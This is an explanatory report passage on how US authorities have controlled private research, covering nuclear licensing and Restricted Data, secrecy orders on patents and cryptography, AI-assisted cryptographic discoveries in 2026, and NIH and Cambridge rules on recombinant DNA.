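The same company, now called Centrus, later built 16 centrifuges to demonstrate production of more highly enriched reactor fuel for the Energy Department. WISE Uranium Project's chronology, *Centrus Portsmouth "American Centrifuge Plant" project, USA*, records that the NRC gave permission in stages. The agency approved the licence amendment in June 2021. Two years later, after checking that Centrus was ready to operate, it let the company put uranium into the machines. In September 2023 it authorised enough material for the first 20 kilograms of product. Staged permission lets a regulator that finds a problem withhold the next approval without revoking a licence it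 has already granted.

### How the NRC keeps track of the uranium

A company with special nuclear material must record what it receives and sends out, measure its stock at set intervals, and compare the results:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 80 and ships 60. It should have 520. If the operator measures 519.6, the inventory difference is 0.4 kilograms. Scales and sampling are imprecise, and some uranium sticks to the inside of pipes, so the operator has to work out whether these causes can explain the gap or someone may have taken material.

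The operator of an enrichment plant must measure the uranium inside the running equipment about every two months and the rest about once a year. It must also guard against unauthorised enrichment. Anyone who holds a gram or more of uranium-235 must report a theft or loss to the NRC within an hour of discovering it.

Inspectors check records, construction and plant operations. They grade most violations from severity level I, the worst, to level IV. Enrichment companies must also follow nuclear secrecy rules. In 2016, inspectors found two level IV violations at Centrus's headquarters, where staff had failed to mark classified drafts properly and had processed classified information on an unapproved computer system.

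The NRC can fine a licensee more than $300,000 a day for each violation, and it can suspend or revoke the licence. Someone who wilfully runs a reactor or holds special nuclear material without a licence can go to prison for up to ten years, or for life if they meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country.

A shutdown can also halt work at a research reactor for years. In February 2021 a fuel element overheated and partly melted in the test reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory in Maryland. The NRC did not let the reactor restart until March 2023. The accident shows that a licence and regular inspections do not guarantee safe operation.

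### Looser rules since 2024

The NRC no longer sets an expiry date on research reactor licences, a change it decided on before the current administration's reforms. Owners used to apply for renewal, which meant persuading the agency that the reactor should keep running. Now they must update their safety analysis every five years instead, which should give the NRC fresher information, but if its staff have doubts about a reactor, they must take action themselves. Testing facilities such as Hermes still have fixed-term licences.

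President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, directs the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to finish approving new reactor designs within 18 months. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports that the order drew criticism for reducing the agency's independence. The wider aim is to quadruple US nuclear power by 2050, according to *NRC seeks new path from safety review to reactor license* (Camacho, 2026).

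Most of the resulting changes concern commercial power plants, but the administration is also changing where companies test prototypes. The Energy and Defense departments have long had the power to authorise certain reactors for research, demonstration and national security. *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that recent orders encourage them to use it more. By March 2026 the start-up Aalo Atomics had assembled a test reactor at Idaho National Laboratory and was waiting for the Energy Department's final approval to start it, according to the investment firm Nucleation Capital (2026). Companies on this route still need government permission for the experiment, but they don't need an NRC licence until they want to build a commercial reactor.

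In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets an applicant for a commercial licence rely on an earlier authorisation by either department. The applicant must show how the earlier work meets the NRC's requirements and deal with any differences in design, site or hazards. Under the executive order, however, the NRC should consider only new risks, not those the departments have already addressed. It is hard to see how the staff can follow that instruction strictly and still judge a design independently.

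One partial answer is to involve the NRC earlier. Guidance signed in December 2025 lets its staff observe the Energy and Defense departments' safety reviews, ask questions and submit comments, according to *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026).

In November 2026 the NRC also announced a rule that narrows the advisory committee's work by concentrating its reviews on new kinds of reactor and other significant safety questions. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change in the agency's announcement, reproduced in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

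### How much time does licensing cost?

Supporters of the reforms think the old system stifled the industry. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications*, from a think tank that favours the changes, points out that only two reactors came into operation under the previous licensing process in nearly 40 years. In a similar case for enrichment, Louisiana Energy Services applied in 1991 to build the country's first private centrifuge plant and withdrew in 1998 without a licence. Supporters also argue that a working test reactor provides better evidence than more paperwork. In an NRC announcement, Jeremy Bowen, who runs the agency's advanced reactor office, said of designs that the departments have tested, "we're going to build on that work, not repeat it".

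Licensing is only part of the delay. Kairos needed a 28-month extension for construction, which is slightly longer than the NRC's entire review of its permit application. Several companies have obtained enrichment licences and not used them. The French company AREVA got one for a plant in Idaho in 2011, never built it, and gave up the licence in 2018. USEC got a licence for a large plant in Ohio in 2007, but in 2013 it said that the project was not viable at market prices without more government support. These cases suggest that faster licensing would produce fewer new plants than its supporters hope. It could still help, because a slow review can ruin a project if prices fall while the company waits.

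The safety argument against the new route is mostly about the Energy Department's independence. The department funds reactor and enrichment projects, so it has an interest in the success of some designs whose tests it approves. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. GAO raised a similar concern about agencies that inspect their own pathogen laboratories.

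The worst accident at an American research or prototype reactor happened outside civilian licensing, when a small experimental Army reactor in Idaho exploded in January 1961 and killed its three operators. A licence might not have saved them, and engineers have learned a great deal since. Many research reactors are so small that a long review would be out of proportion to the danger, which is a fair argument for regulating them more lightly than power plants. It is a weaker argument for exempting a prototype from independent review, because nobody has yet seen how the new design behaves.

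The NRC appears able to work faster without giving up its own review. It took half as long to license GLE's plant as it had for earlier commercial enrichment plants, and its staff still wrote a full safety evaluation and environmental impact statement. Anything they missed may not become clear until the plant is running.

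## Can a government control what private researchers discover?

US nuclear law requires a company to have a licence to hold enriched uranium, and it also covers what the company knows. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as "all data" on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified" because it is secret without anyone having to classify it.

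Other military information is not secret from the start. Under the executive order on classified information, officials can classify something only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, according to *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), in the Federation of American Scientists newsletter Secrecy News. If "all data" in the Atomic Energy Act includes private data, an engineer working at home with her own money could have an idea that she may not lawfully describe to a colleague.

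The Atomic Energy Commission spent much of the 1960s trying to turn this reading into a rule it could apply. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, reconstructed the attempt from the Commission's files in an appendix to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

### How nuclear knowledge became secret

Physicists imposed the first controls on themselves. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the secrecy rules, describes how scientists in the United States withheld several papers in 1940, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. From June 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit reviewed papers on fission before publication.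 Withheld papers would eventually be published under their original dates, so physicists would not lose credit. Self-censorship was easier because the field was tiny and many of its members feared the same enemy.

After the war, Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act emphasised the free exchange of basic science. News of Soviet spying in early 1946 led his committee to favour restrictions instead, and it renamed the section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information". Secretary of War Robert Patterson had told the senators that the Espionage Act did not stop anyone from passing on military information that private persons had discovered. His testimony suggests that Congress knew about private discoveries, but the Act it passed doesn't mention them.

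In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark told the Commission there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover private work. He suggested an amendment to remove doubt, perhaps adding the words "whatever the source of origin". The Commission forwarded his letter to Congress, which did not act on it. The remaining doubt hardly mattered in the 1950s, because companies generally got nuclear secrets through a government contract or an access permit and accepted the secrecy rules in return.

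### The centrifuge companies

In 1960 several American companies asked the Commission about starting research on gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out uranium-235. The request alarmed officials. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reproduces a February 1960 study by Union Carbide, a Commission contractor. The study found that a small secret centrifuge plant, able to make enough uranium for a few weapons, "would not be too difficult" to build. Such a plant would fit into a modest building and need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or more for the existing method.

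But the Commission could not easily refuse, because much of the promising work came from private companies in Western Europe and the government wanted American firms to compete for the world nuclear market. The Commission's first plan, in June 1960, was to add centrifuges to its access permits under Part 25 of its regulations. In exchange for the government's secret data, a company would follow the security rules, share its technical results and license its inventions for government use. The staff noted that this left an obvious gap, because a company that didn't want the data would not need a permit.

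By November the staff had decided to close the gap by applying the rule to everyone in the field. Several companies questioned this when the Commission asked for comments. The final version, in force from 20 April 1961, applied the permit terms "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired". Hewlett points out that this implied an assumption that private centrifuge research would inevitably produce Restricted Data, and that the Commission could therefore regulate a firm that had taken nothing from it.

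### Part 26

The 1961 rule soon looked inadequate. By late 1963, a few companies had contracts abroad for nuclear devices that seemed to fall outside the rule, and others were developing equipment for unrelated purposes that could also help produce weapons material. The Commission's staff proposed a new regulation, Part 26, to cover Restricted Data that private companies generated themselves or that came from abroad. Anyone who wanted to share such data would have to apply for a permit.

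The July 1964 draft openly claimed authority over a person who "may never have been engaged in any Government atomic energy activity". The staff also wanted to take centrifuges out of Part 25, because the Commission's own contractors were far ahead of private industry. Companies could have continued their research, but without government data and under tighter secrecy, which would have ended the original bargain.

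Officials considered banning private parties from sharing or receiving centrifuge secrets altogether. They dropped the idea because it would raise too sharply the question of whether the government was taking property without compensation.

Before asking for public comment, the Commission showed the draft to the Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear industry trade body. Its members worried less about free speech than about their trade secrets, which the Commission had sometimes failed to keep from competitors. They also wanted the regulation to list the kinds of information it covered. The staff revised the draft to address both concerns, which pleased the Forum. The Commission approved the new draft in March 1965, on condition that its lawyers discuss its legal authority with the Justice Department.

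### What "all data" could mean

The Commission argued first from the Act's definition, in which Congress had written "all data" without any exception for private work. Nothing in the records of the 1946 or 1954 debates suggested that Congress wanted one. Franklin Parks, the Commission lawyer in charge of the question, added that the Act made national security its paramount aim. He thought its provisions on information should be read together, in light of the public's fear in 1945 of losing "the secret of the bomb". Section 161(p) allowed the Commission to issue regulations to carry out the Act's purposes, and Parks believed this gave it enough authority.

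Wayne Barrett, of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, went through the Act section by section and found no such power. He made these points:

- Section 141 tells the Commission to control Restricted Data, but only as a statement of policy.
- Section 145 requires contractors and licensees to promise in writing that they will not give uncleared people access. This would be a strange requirement if the Commission already had power over everybody.
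- Section 161(i) lets the Commission protect Restricted Data that someone receives through an activity authorised under the Act, which does not describe a firm working alone.
- The criminal provisions mainly target treasonable conduct and conspiracies.

Barrett admitted that someone could read the definition and some of the criminal provisions as covering private data. But he thought Congress would have said so if it had meant to take such a drastic step.

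Barrett seems to have had the stronger argument. A definition settles which information is secret, but not who has a duty to keep it secret or which agency can enforce that duty. Hewlett concludes that Parks did not really refute Barrett but put the regulation in a more favourable historical context. The Justice Department nevertheless gave way in 1966, provided that the Commission removed the references to criminal penalties. The Commission would have to seek a court injunction instead.

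When the Commission published Part 26 for comment in 1967, the New York City Bar Association's atomic energy committee called the definition "fragile support" for such a limit on private rights. It argued that Congress could not have settled the question in 1946 or 1954, because significant private research began only later. It also thought the rule violated constitutional protections of free speech and due process. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that the rule was a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs.

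The staff tried to answer the complaint of vagueness by defining the secret subjects more precisely, but colleagues objected that the precise definitions left loopholes. Regulators of materials have less of this problem, because "plutonium" is an exact term and printing it in a regulation reveals no secrets. Regulators of undiscovered ideas must either describe them broadly, and cover harmless work too, or guess what someone will find.

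A revised version in December 1967 did not satisfy the Bar committee or, this time, the Atomic Industrial Forum, which advised the Commission to ask Congress for clear authority. In January 1969 the commissioners, still unconvinced, sent the legal questions to outside experts, and never issued the rule.

### Contracts instead of rules

Later in 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan company, consulted the Commission about its fusion research. The company was exploring whether powerful, very short laser pulses could heat fuel pellets until they fused, and the research might also help someone design a hydrogen bomb. Part 26 would have covered this case. Without it, the Commission went back to the no-cost contract, an arrangement from the 1950s that gave it a legal basis for controlling the information without paying for the research.

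The Commission's general counsel had criticised such contracts two years earlier. Unlike a regulation, which treats everyone alike, a contract depends on what each company will accept, and he called it "very unorthodox" to require private individuals to sign one. A contract avoided the question of statutory power, but it's less clear how voluntary it was, since refusing to sign would not have changed the government's view that a company's results were secret.

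KMS's work also shows how secrecy could delay a patent. Keith Brueckner, a physicist at its subsidiary KMS Fusion, applied for a patent on fuel pellets in July 1970. The government put the application under a secrecy order that October and lifted it four years later. The Patent Office then refused the patent because it considered the pellets an atomic weapon. An appeals court reversed the refusal in June 1980 because the invention also had peaceful uses. The field's original ideas had been new when Brueckner applied, almost ten years earlier.

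### SILEX, and the cases before it

The Energy Department, which inherited the Commission's secrecy powers, used them publicly in 2001. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers since 1992, and in 1996 USEC bought the rights to develop it further. The department's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that parts of the process were now Restricted Data, although private researchers had developed them. Global Laser Enrichment plans to use this technology at Paducah.

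The department had to announce the decision under a regulation it adopted in 1998, after public interest groups had criticised the idea of secret private data. Under that regulation, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can use the power, and they must do so in writing and notify the public. An official told Secrecy News that the process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the decision. They had little reason to, since enrichment companies have to follow nuclear secrecy rules anyway, and secrecy may also keep rivals away from their technology.

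*A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, called SILEX the only known case of the government classifying privately developed technology. The newsletter Secrecy News later repeated the claim, then published a correction. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, the head of classification at the Energy Department, remembered at least one other case, involving a different laser method for separating isotopes. His predecessor, Bryan Siebert, recalled that the government had also treated some of KMS Fusion's technology as classified. Weston-Dawkes also pointed to a 1972 public notice in which the Atomic Energy Commission told "any person" working on isotope separation to report once a process had been demonstrated.

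Even the corrected list probably understates how often the government has done this. In 1980 the department was sponsoring 76 secrecy orders on privately owned patent applications. One of its lawyers told the House Committee on Government Operations that staff could recall only one order in the previous 14 years on a privately developed invention that did not contain Restricted Data. Formal declarations were rare, but the government could also control private nuclear work less visibly through the Patent Office.

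### Why *The Progressive* settled nothing

In 1979 the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had little scientific training. He had compiled the article from published material and conversations with government scientists, and he maintained that everything in it was already public. The judge found that the article contained previously unpublished concepts. On 26 March he granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked publication while the case continued, because he thought the danger to life outweighed the delay to the press.

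Chuck Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons, thought anyone could work out Morland's concepts from public sources. He explained why in an 18-page letter to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The Energy Department classified the letter, and the Justice Department tried to stop a California student newspaper from printing it. On 16 September 1979 the *Madison Press Connection* published the whole letter. The government dropped its case against the magazine because there was no longer a secret to protect.

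No appeals court therefore ruled on whether "all data" covers private citizens, or whether the Constitution allows it to. The injunction shows that one judge was willing to stop publication about the hydrogen bomb, at least temporarily. It is little guide to how courts would treat private laboratories because, as Secrecy News points out, Morland was writing about things that government scientists had already discovered and classified, whereas SILEX was a new invention.

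Representative Paul McCloskey urged Congress in 1980 to resolve the uncertainty. He complained that the government was using the threat of prosecution to keep scientists quiet, while conceding that a prosecution would probably fail. An untested law may have been more useful to the government than one a court had narrowed.

### Patents and codes

Outside nuclear technology, the main control on private discoveries is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which works through patent applications. The Patent Office sends defence agencies the applications they might want to keep secret. If an agency head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must accept that opinion, withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret.

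An inventor who never applies for a patent avoids a secrecy order, but also gives up ownership of the idea. Nuclear inventors who don't apply for a patent must still report useful discoveries to the Energy Department.

The Act promises compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations found that the right was "more illusory than real". The main defence patent board had requested over 41,000 secrecy orders in 40 years, but the Defense Department had received only 29 compensation claims since 1945. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. The Federation of American Scientists reported that 5,520 orders were in effect in September 2014, only 97 of them new that year.

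It is hard to say how much knowledge the orders have suppressed. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* quotes Steven Aftergood of FAS, who studies inventions released from secrecy and finds most of them "fairly mundane". The agencies may be keeping the more important ones secret. The same article reports that a $63,000 settlement with two Michigan inventors ended a lawsuit that could have tested the Act.

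This system met the most public resistance in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking service, had the field largely to itself until the 1970s, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Academics and small companies then began to make their own discoveries.

In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order on an encryption device he had tried to patent. The order carried a possible $10,000 fine and two years in prison, and included no instructions for appealing. Engineers in Seattle received another order for a cheap voice scrambler. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reports that both orders caused a public outcry, and that the government withdrew the first in June 1978 and the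 second in October.

The NSA had been divided over the scrambler from the start. An internal history quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) shows that two NSA directorates saw no reason for secrecy because Carl Nicolai, one of the inventors, had used well-known techniques. The operations directorate disagreed. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that when the NSA changed its mind, it said only that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived".

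The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, a university association, recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The arrangement spared researchers another round of secrecy orders, but it could not stop the spread of a subject that people were studying all over the world. In the 1990s the government tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed.

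### The code-breaking discoveries of 2026

AI has revived the dispute. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, and Anthropic published the details.

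It handled its next findings very differently. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. They are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

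The joint statement does not mention any order to keep quiet, but a Reuters report published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused this kind of research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had reportedly been waiting since October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports the request, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. It adds that officials feared China might steal the work, and compares the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

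According to Reuters, the NSA is considering stricter controls, including requiring security clearances for sensitive work and seeing significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The older laws are of little use here because Restricted Data covers only nuclear subjects, the Invention Secrecy Act applies only when there is a patent application, and the executive order does not cover wholly private information. The NSA could perhaps use export controls or contracts, or ask Congress for new powers. For now it seems to depend on cooperation, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with KMS.

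The companies have cooperated so far, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to make these decisions. But their joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign AI companies would do the work instead.

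Secrecy also causes a more immediate problem, because outsiders cannot check a danger that nobody will describe. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that mixed messages from government and industry left even security experts struggling to judge the threat. On 2 December the NSA called for an urgent upgrade of encryption, while a separate government statement the same day said there was no immediate and widespread threat. It is still sensible to withhold details of an attack while people replace vulnerable systems, which is when the case for secrecy is strongest. The need for secrecy is a weaker reason to stop the research, because defenders also need to know what is broken.

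### Keeping a secret and guarding uranium

A secrecy regime depends on researchers to report their own discoveries, because inspectors cannot inventory ideas the way they can weigh uranium. The 1972 notice on isotope separation had this weakness. The Commission could instruct a researcher only after learning of the work, and a researcher who expected to lose control of an invention had a reason not to report it.

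Secrecy must also hold everywhere at once. Stealing ten kilograms of uranium from one plant does not make the locks on other plants useless, but a single published copy of Hansen's letter ended the government's case. In 1960 American officials worried that keeping their own centrifuge work secret would be pointless if West Germany and the Netherlands continued to work openly, and they wanted both countries to classify their research. Centrifuge work did become secret, but in the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan stole blueprints from a Dutch plant and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later supplied Iran and North Korea.

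Withholding research from publication can reveal that secret work is under way. In the early 1940s, a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had almost stopped publishing on the atomic nucleus and concluded that the work had become secret. The December 2026 announcements have a similar drawback. By revealing that a weakness exists, they give mathematicians a much better reason to look for it.

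Information controls also apply to people wherever they go. A company can free itself of a uranium licence by returning the uranium, but its staff cannot return what they know. If the NSA requires clearances, AI companies may have to keep foreign employees away from the research or seek exemptions for them. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

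The government has had the most success controlling private research when the secret depended on something physical. An enrichment company needs uranium, a large plant and a licence, so officials can identify it and withhold what it needs. A cryptographer needs none of these, and the AI companies fall in between. According to VandeHei, they told the government that they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, and officials can detect computing power on that scale much more easily than an idea.

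## Why did the US rules on recombinant DNA follow federal money?

Federal law requires anyone in the United States who wants to hold enriched uranium or live anthrax to get the government's permission, whoever pays for the work. Congress never passed a similar law for genetic engineering. The main rules came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. NIH attached the rules to its grants, so it had no power over a company that didn't want a grant.

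### What scientists feared

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. Typically, they use enzymes to cut a gene out of one organism's DNA and insert it into a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA. Bacteria that take up the plasmid copy the gene when they multiply and may also make the protein it encodes. Drug companies produce human insulin this way.

In the early 1970s, researchers most often used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, as the host for recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to give it DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people. Researchers also worried about bacteria that acquired a gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance. These dangers were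 conjectural, because nobody had fallen ill and nobody could estimate how likely they were.

After a conference in 1973, two of its chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* quotes their warning that the new molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public". The Academy set up a committee under Berg, which in 1974 called for a voluntary moratorium on the experiments that worried scientists most. According to the National Academies, the committee also asked NIH to organise a study of the hazards and write guidelines.

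In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to end the moratorium. They agreed that most of the research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, and that a few experiments should wait. The participants had a strong interest in getting back to work, and the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Still, researchers rarely stop promising work before an accident has happened.

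### The 1976 Guidelines

NIH turned the Asilomar plan into detailed rules in June 1976. The NIH Guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, little more than good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks and sealed cabinets like those used for the deadliest viruses. They also set three levels of biological containment for work in *E. coli*. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain that survives poorly in the gut. EK2 meant a strain so weakened that no more than one in 100 million bacteria should preserve the new DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 meant that tests in animals or people had confirmed this.

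A researcher could use less of one kind of protection by using more of the other. For example, cloning random pieces of primate DNA generally required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. The Guidelines banned some experiments, including cloning genes for potent toxins and deliberately releasing altered organisms into the environment. They also banned growing more than ten litres of a culture containing potentially harmful recombinant DNA, unless NIH made an exception.

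The first version of the rules bound only recombinant DNA research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). An interagency committee then persuaded the other federal agencies that funded such research to require compliance too. Each institution had to set up a biosafety committee to review projects.

The penalty for breaking the rules was loss of funding. In the best-known case, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approvals. NIH took away some of his grant money and put his other research under closer supervision. The sanction worked because Cline depended on NIH funding, and it would not have affected a privately funded scientist.

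### One grant can bind a whole institution

In 1978 NIH greatly expanded the scope of its Guidelines without any new law. Since then they have covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that receives NIH money for any such research.

If a university has 50 recombinant DNA projects and NIH pays for one while companies and charities pay for the rest, all 50 must follow the Guidelines. If a company-funded project breaks them, NIH can suspend its support for recombinant DNA research across the university. This stops scientists from avoiding the rules by paying for risky experiments with private money. The rule also makes sense for safety, since bacteria that escape from a privately funded bench endanger everyone in the building.

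The same principle applies to a company that accepts an NIH grant for recombinant DNA work, though not to a competitor without one.

The institution-wide rule gives NIH a great deal of leverage, but NIH may be reluctant to use all of it. Cutting off a university would halt the work of many scientists who had done nothing wrong and waste research that taxpayers had already paid for. In Cline's case, NIH penalised the researcher and left the university's other grants in place.

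### Why Congress left companies out

In March 1977 the interagency committee concluded that no existing law, or combination of laws, clearly covered all recombinant DNA research. The Toxic Substances Control Act exempted small quantities used for research. The government could make rules against communicable disease under the Public Health Service Act, but to cover all the research it would have needed reason to think that all recombinant organisms might cause disease. The committee recommended a new law that would bind private laboratories as well.

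Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission that would license laboratories, and his bill let cities and states set stricter standards. Representative Paul Rogers preferred to leave regulation to the health department and to limit local rules.

Scientists lobbied hard against the stricter proposals, which they thought would create a permanent bureaucracy to police a hypothetical danger. They also had new evidence from a June 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in infectious disease concluded that adding genes to the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic pathogen. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that autumn, and none of the later versions became law.

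The gap may have seemed tolerable because most of the research was still done in universities, where the Guidelines already applied. It mattered more as the industry grew, but by then the public fear that had given Congress its best opportunity to cover companies had faded.

### What companies did without a law

Companies particularly disliked the Guidelines' ten-litre limit, which made manufacturing impossible, and sending research plans to a government committee, which risked revealing trade secrets.

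In 1980 NIH introduced a voluntary scheme to deal with these worries. A company could register its own biosafety committee and submit projects for review, and NIH would protect its confidential information as far as the law allowed. NIH still advised firms to consider applying for a patent before submitting anything. The scheme carried no penalties, and NIH had no right to inspect a company that stayed out.

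The rules could matter a good deal even to a private firm such as Genentech, founded near San Francisco in 1976. Its scientists and their academic partners built the genes for human insulin chemically, which avoided the severe restrictions on cloning natural human DNA, and produced the hormone in bacteria in 1978. A rival Harvard team working with natural DNA had to fly to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to find suitable containment. Eli Lilly, which was going to manufacture Genentech's insulin, later asked NIH for permission to exceed ten litres, and NIH agreed.

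These firms had good reasons to cooperate. They needed the Food and Drug Administration to approve their products, they worked closely with universities, and an accident could have revived the bills in Congress. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported in 1981 that officials at Biogen, another early biotechnology company, had said they would be happy to follow the NIH rules.

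Such statements are weak evidence of what happened inside company laboratories. Lilly's application shows that a major manufacturer took the Guidelines seriously, but firms that ignored them had no reason to tell NIH. Without industry-wide inspections, nobody could measure the compliance rate. The lack of a known disaster doesn't prove that companies complied either, because most of the work turned out much safer than scientists had feared.

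### Cambridge made the Guidelines binding

Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated the research more directly. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory there, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci led the opposition. The city council asked for a pause while a board of residents, mostly without scientific training, studied the risks. The board recommended letting the research go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council passed an ordinance 9–0 in February 1977.

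The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH Guidelines to "all recombinant DNA experiments" in the city, whoever paid for them. The city could fine violators $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories. The ordinance went beyond the Guidelines by requiring laboratories to test their altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and to try to detect whether any had colonised their workers, for instance by monitoring gut bacteria. A city committee reviewed proposals and visited sites, and the city banned experiments that needed more than P3 physical containment and EK2 biological containment.

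In 1981, after Biogen announced plans to come to Cambridge, the council extended the rules to large-scale manufacturing. According to The Harvard Crimson, private manufacturers were the main target. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) consolidated the system. It expressly covers corporations and requires a permit renewed every year. Permit holders must accept inspections, submit the minutes of their biosafety committees and share the cost of the city's staff. The fine is now $300 per violation per day. That is trivial for a drug company, so the power to revoke a permit matters much more. The city normally has to hold a hearing first, but in an emergency it can close a laboratory at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

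Biotech firms came to Cambridge despite its rules. Lipson and Chalfen (2000), in *Local recombinant DNA ordinance*, counted more than 40 firms doing recombinant DNA research or production in the city, which had about 100,000 people. The historian Robin Scheffler argues in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* that regulation helped to anchor the industry there. This is plausible, because a company that met the city's published rules could build an expensive laboratory without worrying that the council might ban its work. But Cambridge also had Harvard, MIT and their graduates, and firms might have come under almost any tolerable rules. The case is better evidence that binding rules on research need not drive companies away than that such rules attract them.

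Eight other cities and two states passed laws on DNA research, according to Cambridge Day. The City of Lowell (1990), also in Massachusetts, set up a committee to oversee all recombinant DNA work in the city. Local laws could cover companies that NIH could not regulate, but a firm that disliked them could move to another town. European governments instead required notification nationally.

### NIH loosened the rules as evidence came in

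NIH revised the Guidelines in 1978 to exempt some experiments and lower the containment required for others. By 1980 most work with the standard *E. coli* strain needed only the simplest precautions. The 1982 version replaced the outright bans with case-by-case review. Before that revision, NIH's advisers considered making the whole system voluntary, a proposal that Fogelman notes reflected doubt about whether the dangers of recombinant DNA were unique, but they decided to keep the duties for funded institutions.

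Hoffmann (2013) describes biotechnology regulation in general as growing or shrinking with the perceived risk. Grant conditions made such changes easy, because NIH could revise them without asking Congress. Kennedy's commission might have kept strict rules for much longer. But a president can tighten grant conditions just as easily, with little warning to scientists.

### The July 2026 policy

President Donald Trump did this in May 2025 with Executive Order 14292, which targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful in certain ways. NIH immediately stopped accepting applications for such work, according to its *Implementation Update*, and the next month it began terminating or suspending existing projects. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis.

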